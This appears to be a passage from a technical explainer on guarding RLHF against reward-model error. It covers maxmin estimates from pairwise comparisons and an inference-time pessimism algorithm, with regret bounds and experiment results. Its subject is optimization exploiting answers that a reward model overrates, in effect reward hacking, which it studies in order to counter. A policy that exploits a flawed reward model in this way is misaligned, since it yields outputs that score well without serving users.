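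The objection is weaker when a developer chooses n or τ once than when they alternate between labelling and training. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own explanation of Ellsberg's choices also gives a reason for caution. They suggest that people carry over a habit from situations where an opponent can manipulate the odds, and that the habit is a mistake with an urn because its contents are fixed. Optimization against a reward model resembles the situations where the habit makes sense, because it shifts probability toward outputs the model overrates.

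### Pessimistic estimates from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply maxmin to a reward model learned from n comparisons. They assume that the true reward is θᵀz, where z is a known vector of d features of the prompt and answer. Ordinary training gives an estimate θ̂. The uncertainty set contains every θ close enough to it:

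(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ) ≤ f²

Σ plays much the same part as H in the Bayesian linear head, so the set is wide in directions the comparisons hardly tested. The constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The method scores each policy by its worst case over the set, which works out to

θ̂ᵀg − f · √(gᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹g)

where g is the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector. The second term is a penalty for unfamiliar features.

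The reference vector is needed because comparisons don't determine which score counts as zero. For example, if two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives information about the second feature but not the first, which they share. Without a reference, the penalty on the shared feature grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Subtracting the reference vector (1, 0) from both feature vectors removes this penalty.

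If the true θ is in the set, regret is at most twice the best policy's penalty, even if the reward model badly overrates some other answer. The chosen policy's true value is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the best policy's worst-case value because the method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. The best policy's worst-case value is at most two penalties below its true value. With enough comparisons covering the best policy's features, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). No method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

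Ordinary maximization lacks this protection. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which ordinary maximization loses at least 0.1 points on average, regardless of the number of comparisons. On the same problem, the pessimistic method's loss shrinks toward zero as the number of comparisons grows.

The developer doesn't have to guess the size of the error, because f is calculated from the number of comparisons and the assumed limits on the features and weights. But the resulting bound can be too large to use. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, the bound includes a factor of about 150. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.1, so the product is 15, which is more than the full ten-point range of rewards even before multiplying by an unspecified constant and the coverage term.

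The linear form is also a strong assumption. It requires fixed features that capture everything relevant to the reward, and annotators who follow a single Bradley-Terry model. Like the linear head's uncertainty, the set doesn't protect against a bias that all the annotators share. The exact method may not be practical for neural networks, and Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, including penalties for moving away from the starting policy. These penalties also discourage good answers that are unfamiliar.

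### Pessimism when choosing among samples

Huang and colleagues start from a finished reward model and ask how to choose among sampled answers. In best-of-n, n sets both the chance of drawing a good answer and how extreme the selection is. Their pessimistic algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the two separately. For a given β, it aims to sample from

π(y) = π₀(y) · max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β}

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy maximizes the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy. An answer's weight rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially, so one very high score has less influence.

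The algorithm draws n answers to estimate λ, then goes through sampled answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Once n is large enough, drawing more answers brings the result closer to the target policy without making selection more extreme.

In the ten-answer example, where the worthless answer has the top score, the target policies are:

| β | Average true reward | Share of worthless answers |
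|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 19% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% |

At β = 2, the average true reward stays near 5.5 however many answers the developer draws, while under best-of-n it approaches zero. But a β of 0.1 is no safer than best-of-n with a very large n, so the developer still has to choose how cautious to be.

With ε again standing for the root-mean-square error and C for the coverage coefficient, the regret is, up to constant factors, at most

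√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

The second term is the regret caused by caution, and the third is the regret caused by trusting the scores too much. Choosing β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, which lets the algorithm reach the lower limit on regret.

This choice requires knowing both ε and C for the prompt in question. Suppose C is 25 and ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best β is then 0.002, and the three terms add up to 0.15. A developer who underestimates ε by a factor of ten sets β to 0.0002, and the total rises to 0.56, almost all of it from trusting the scores too much. A developer who overestimates ε by a factor of ten gets the same total, mostly from excessive caution. Since ε is an average over the starting policy's outputs, an estimate from a sample that misses rare, severe errors will be too low.

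Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three sets of questions with checkable answers, using four reward models and the language model Phi-3-Mini. They chose the best β for each combination of question set and reward model, and compared the results with best-of-8,192. Pessimism had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. With the weakest reward model, on grade-school mathematics, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%, a gain within the margin of error.

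They suggest that the differences were small because answers were either right or wrong. The ideal policy then gives every correct answer equal probability, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal in that case. Selecting the best β also required the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have in advance. Even with the best β, pessimism did slightly worse than best-of-8,192 on all three sets of questions with one of the stronger reward models.
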